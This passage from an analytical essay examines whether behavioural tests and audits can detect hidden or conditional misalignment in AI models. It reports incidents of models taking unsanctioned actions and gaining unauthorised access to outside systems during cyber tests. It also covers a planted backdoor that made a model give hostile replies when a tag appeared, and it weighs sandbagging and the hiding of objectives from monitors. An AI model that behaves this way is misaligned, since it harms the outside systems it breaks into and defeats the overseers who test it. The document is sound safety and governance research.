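Planted objectives could make auditors look better than they are. Marks and colleagues' training data contained documents describing the errors that the model exploited, so auditors could find the objective by reading them. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents. The teams also knew they were playing an auditing game, whereas a company's own staff might search less hard when they expect to find nothing.

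There could also be a bias in the other direction, because the people who plant an objective often work hard to hide it, as in the sandbagging exercise, whereas ordinary training has no such purpose. An accidental fault may be poorly hidden and show up in many places. If so, finding a deliberately hidden objective would be encouraging, and failing to find one would not mean that auditors will miss faults that arise naturally.

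This question does not arise for natural failures, several of which occurred in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of the British tests described earlier. At that rate, an audit of ten similar runs would miss the behaviour about 10 percent of the time. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so audits without those conditions might have missed it much more often.

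Evaluators can also check a search against known incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across them while preparing material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and found a fourth incident.

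The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is reassuring, but the searchers already knew what these incidents looked like, and a search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

Natural examples are also a biased sample, because researchers can collect only the failures that somebody noticed, and these are probably easier to detect than the rest. A detection rate measured on them therefore likely overstates the rate for failures that nobody has found yet.

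### Does training favour consistent behaviour?

The prior and the pass rate both depend on what training tends to produce. A model that pursues the wrong goal everywhere should often fail an ordinary test, while one that behaves badly only under certain conditions may pass almost every time.

One argument for expecting consistency is that conditional behaviour needs extra machinery, because the network has to contain both behaviours and some way to choose between them. As Cohen and Hutter argued about deceptive alignment, training tends to remove machinery that earns no reward.

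The general success of neural networks is also evidence for consistency. Of the functions that fit any given set of training examples, far more give nonsense on other inputs than give sensible answers. Yet networks often answer new questions well, so training must favour regular functions over arbitrary ones.

Counting possible goals is a poor way to judge how likely deceptive alignment is if training does not choose evenly among them. The crude version of the argument against trusting a pass relies on such a count. It holds that almost any goal could lead to deceptive alignment, while only a few goals are what the trainers want. The same kind of counting would lead us to predict, wrongly, that networks never generalise.

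A better argument for conditional behaviour is that the simplest goal may be the wrong one. "Give the answer the grader will reward" could be simpler to learn than "give patients good advice", but it leads to good behaviour only while a competent grader is present. Useful models must learn to respond differently in different situations anyway. The medicines model should discuss a lethal dose with a poison specialist but not with a suicidal patient. A network that can already make such distinctions may need little extra machinery to behave differently when nobody is checking.

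Training can also sharpen an existing condition for misbehavior. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write hostile replies when its prompt contained a particular tag. They then searched for prompts without the tag that also produced hostile replies, and trained the model not to respond to those prompts with hostility. This largely stopped the hostile replies when the tag was absent, but the model still gave them when it was present. The experiment shows that correcting visible failures can leave hidden ones in place. It does not show how often such a condition arises naturally, because the researchers planted this one.

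Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about later ones. A good record for earlier models supports a lower prior probability that the next one is misaligned, but less so if the next model is much more capable or trained very differently.

RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, gives about a 90 percent probability that current AIs reasonably balance what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If that is true now, he gives an 80 percent probability that it will stay true up to early superintelligence, so the probability of both is 72 percent. But he thinks bad behaviour on the few remaining inputs could leave more than a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe. In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt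 leaned towards thinking that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals.

Their disagreement affects how useful a pass is, because tests address most of the danger if Cotton-Barratt is right but leave most of it in place if RohanS is right. For example, the 10 percent prior could be split equally between consistently misaligned models, which pass 10 percent of the time, and conditionally misaligned models, which pass 99 percent of the time. A pass then reduces the probability of consistent misalignment from 5 to about 0.5 percent, while the probability of conditional misalignment stays at about 5 percent. The total falls to 5.7 percent, about nine tenths of which is conditional misalignment.

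### What a safety argument must state

A company that bases a safety argument on indistinguishability has to give readers enough detail to estimate these pass rates. The table lists what it should state, with an example for the medicines model. The last column applies the list to a real argument, which Anthropic made in August 2026 and METR reviewed in October, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low.

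| Item | Medicines model | Anthropic's argument and METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Pharmacists who give dangerous advice in 0.2 percent of replies | No single trusted system, though one claim draws on earlier Anthropic models |
| Tester class | One named check for dangerous advice | Anthropic's assessments and monitors, then three reviewers |
| Access | Questions and replies only | For the reviewers, Anthropic's internal report |
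| Input distribution | Patients' saved first messages | Mainly tests, training and use inside Anthropic |
| Sample count | 34,000 replies from each system | No new samples in the review |
| Smallest detectable difference | 0.1 percentage points | Unclear |
| Assumptions about untested conditions | Future questions resemble the saved ones, and the model cannot detect the test | Models cannot easily hide misalignment, and it will not appear suddenly as they grow |

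Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) doesn't need a single target, because it was not meant to prove indistinguishability. But an argument that testers would have noticed serious misalignment still needs most of the other items. The report's first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to evade Anthropic's oversight. In terms of Bayes' rule, this is a claim that misaligned models would rarely pass. Many of the later claims depend on it, because they treat the lack of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little misalignment.

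Anthropic also draws different conclusions about consistent and conditional misalignment. It calls unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour "very unlikely". For misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low. One limitation it acknowledges is that models may be better at hiding misalignment, or more aware of tests, than it believes.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had succeeded. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. METR's agreement therefore gives little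 support to the claim that the models are aligned, and the main reason for it will weaken as capabilities grow.

The reviewers did a fairly lightweight review that relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. Material missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

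METR has had more access in other reviews. In March 2026, Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and other materials for *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. In November 2026, Anthropic provided extensive non-public data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In the second review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research. More access does not guarantee a correct conclusion, but it lets reviewers check more than the company's own summary.

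### Behavioural tests in governance

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly expect evidence that behavioural tests cannot provide. They distinguish claims that a model does something from claims that it lacks some hidden property. One clear success in a behavioural test is enough to show that a model has a dangerous skill, and such tests can often put useful bounds on how biased a model is. But they cannot distinguish a model that conceals an objective throughout testing from one that never had it, as in Santos-Grueiro's theorem.

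One paper calls a safety claim fragile if independent testers can't reproduce the evidence for it, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. For 21 laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, the paper compares the access needed to check each one's claims with the access independent testers normally get. None of the seven cases it discusses in detail gave testers enough access to check every claim.

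Singapore's AI Verify programme came closest, because it breaks broad principles into specific tests. California's SB-53 did worst of the seven. An earlier bill, SB-1047, would have required an outside party to assess safety, but SB-53 kept only the focus on catastrophic risk and relied on disclosure instead. These ratings involve judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts.

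Aviation and medicine also rely on tests and on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Seth and Sankarapu answer this objection by arguing that engineers and doctors understand their systems' likely failures better, and that physics and chemistry limit what those systems can do. The distinction is fair, but behavioural tests can still help detect hidden objectives. Although the model in their example hides perfectly and passes 100 percent of the time, tests provide evidence against every misaligned model that hides less well. If current models are poor at hiding, a pass may rule out much of the danger today, but it may rule out very little in a few years if models get better at hiding.

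Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are the best evidence for many claims, and they want laws to say how much weight such tests can bear. They also propose a voluntary trial of three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a safety behaviour, such as refusal, applies to a prompt;
- an experiment that changes parts of the network to see which ones the behaviour depends on;
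- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.

An independent tester would try to reproduce the results on secure hardware that keeps the weights secret, and would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small-scale experiments of this kind are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models.

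The trial would cover only claims that a tester can check on a set of examples, such as "the model refuses to help make biological weapons", so it would not directly test for hidden objectives. Even if the trial showed how refusal works, a different part of the network could still pursue another goal. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that internal evidence might be just as fragile as behavioural evidence. They hope that agreement between three methods will help, although a company could train its model to satisfy all three.

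*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* gives another reason for caution. It sets out eight requirements for audits of a model's internals and finds that current methods fail two. The methods cannot automatically locate the relevant parts of large models. They also cannot produce a faithful explanation of what those parts do that uses terms a doctor or lawyer would use and states how much of the behaviour it covers.

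Seth and Sankarapu would substantially revise their position if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone, or if internal evidence proved no better than good behavioural tests at separating aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. Audits of models with planted objectives could measure both, provided they covered enough models and different teams had different access to the same models.

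Cotra, who works with METR, thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. An investigator who reports only that the risk is low asks readers to accept a prior and a pass rate they haven't seen. If the investigator also publishes how many planted models the audit missed, readers with priors of 50 percent and 1 percent can each work out how much the pass should change their estimate.
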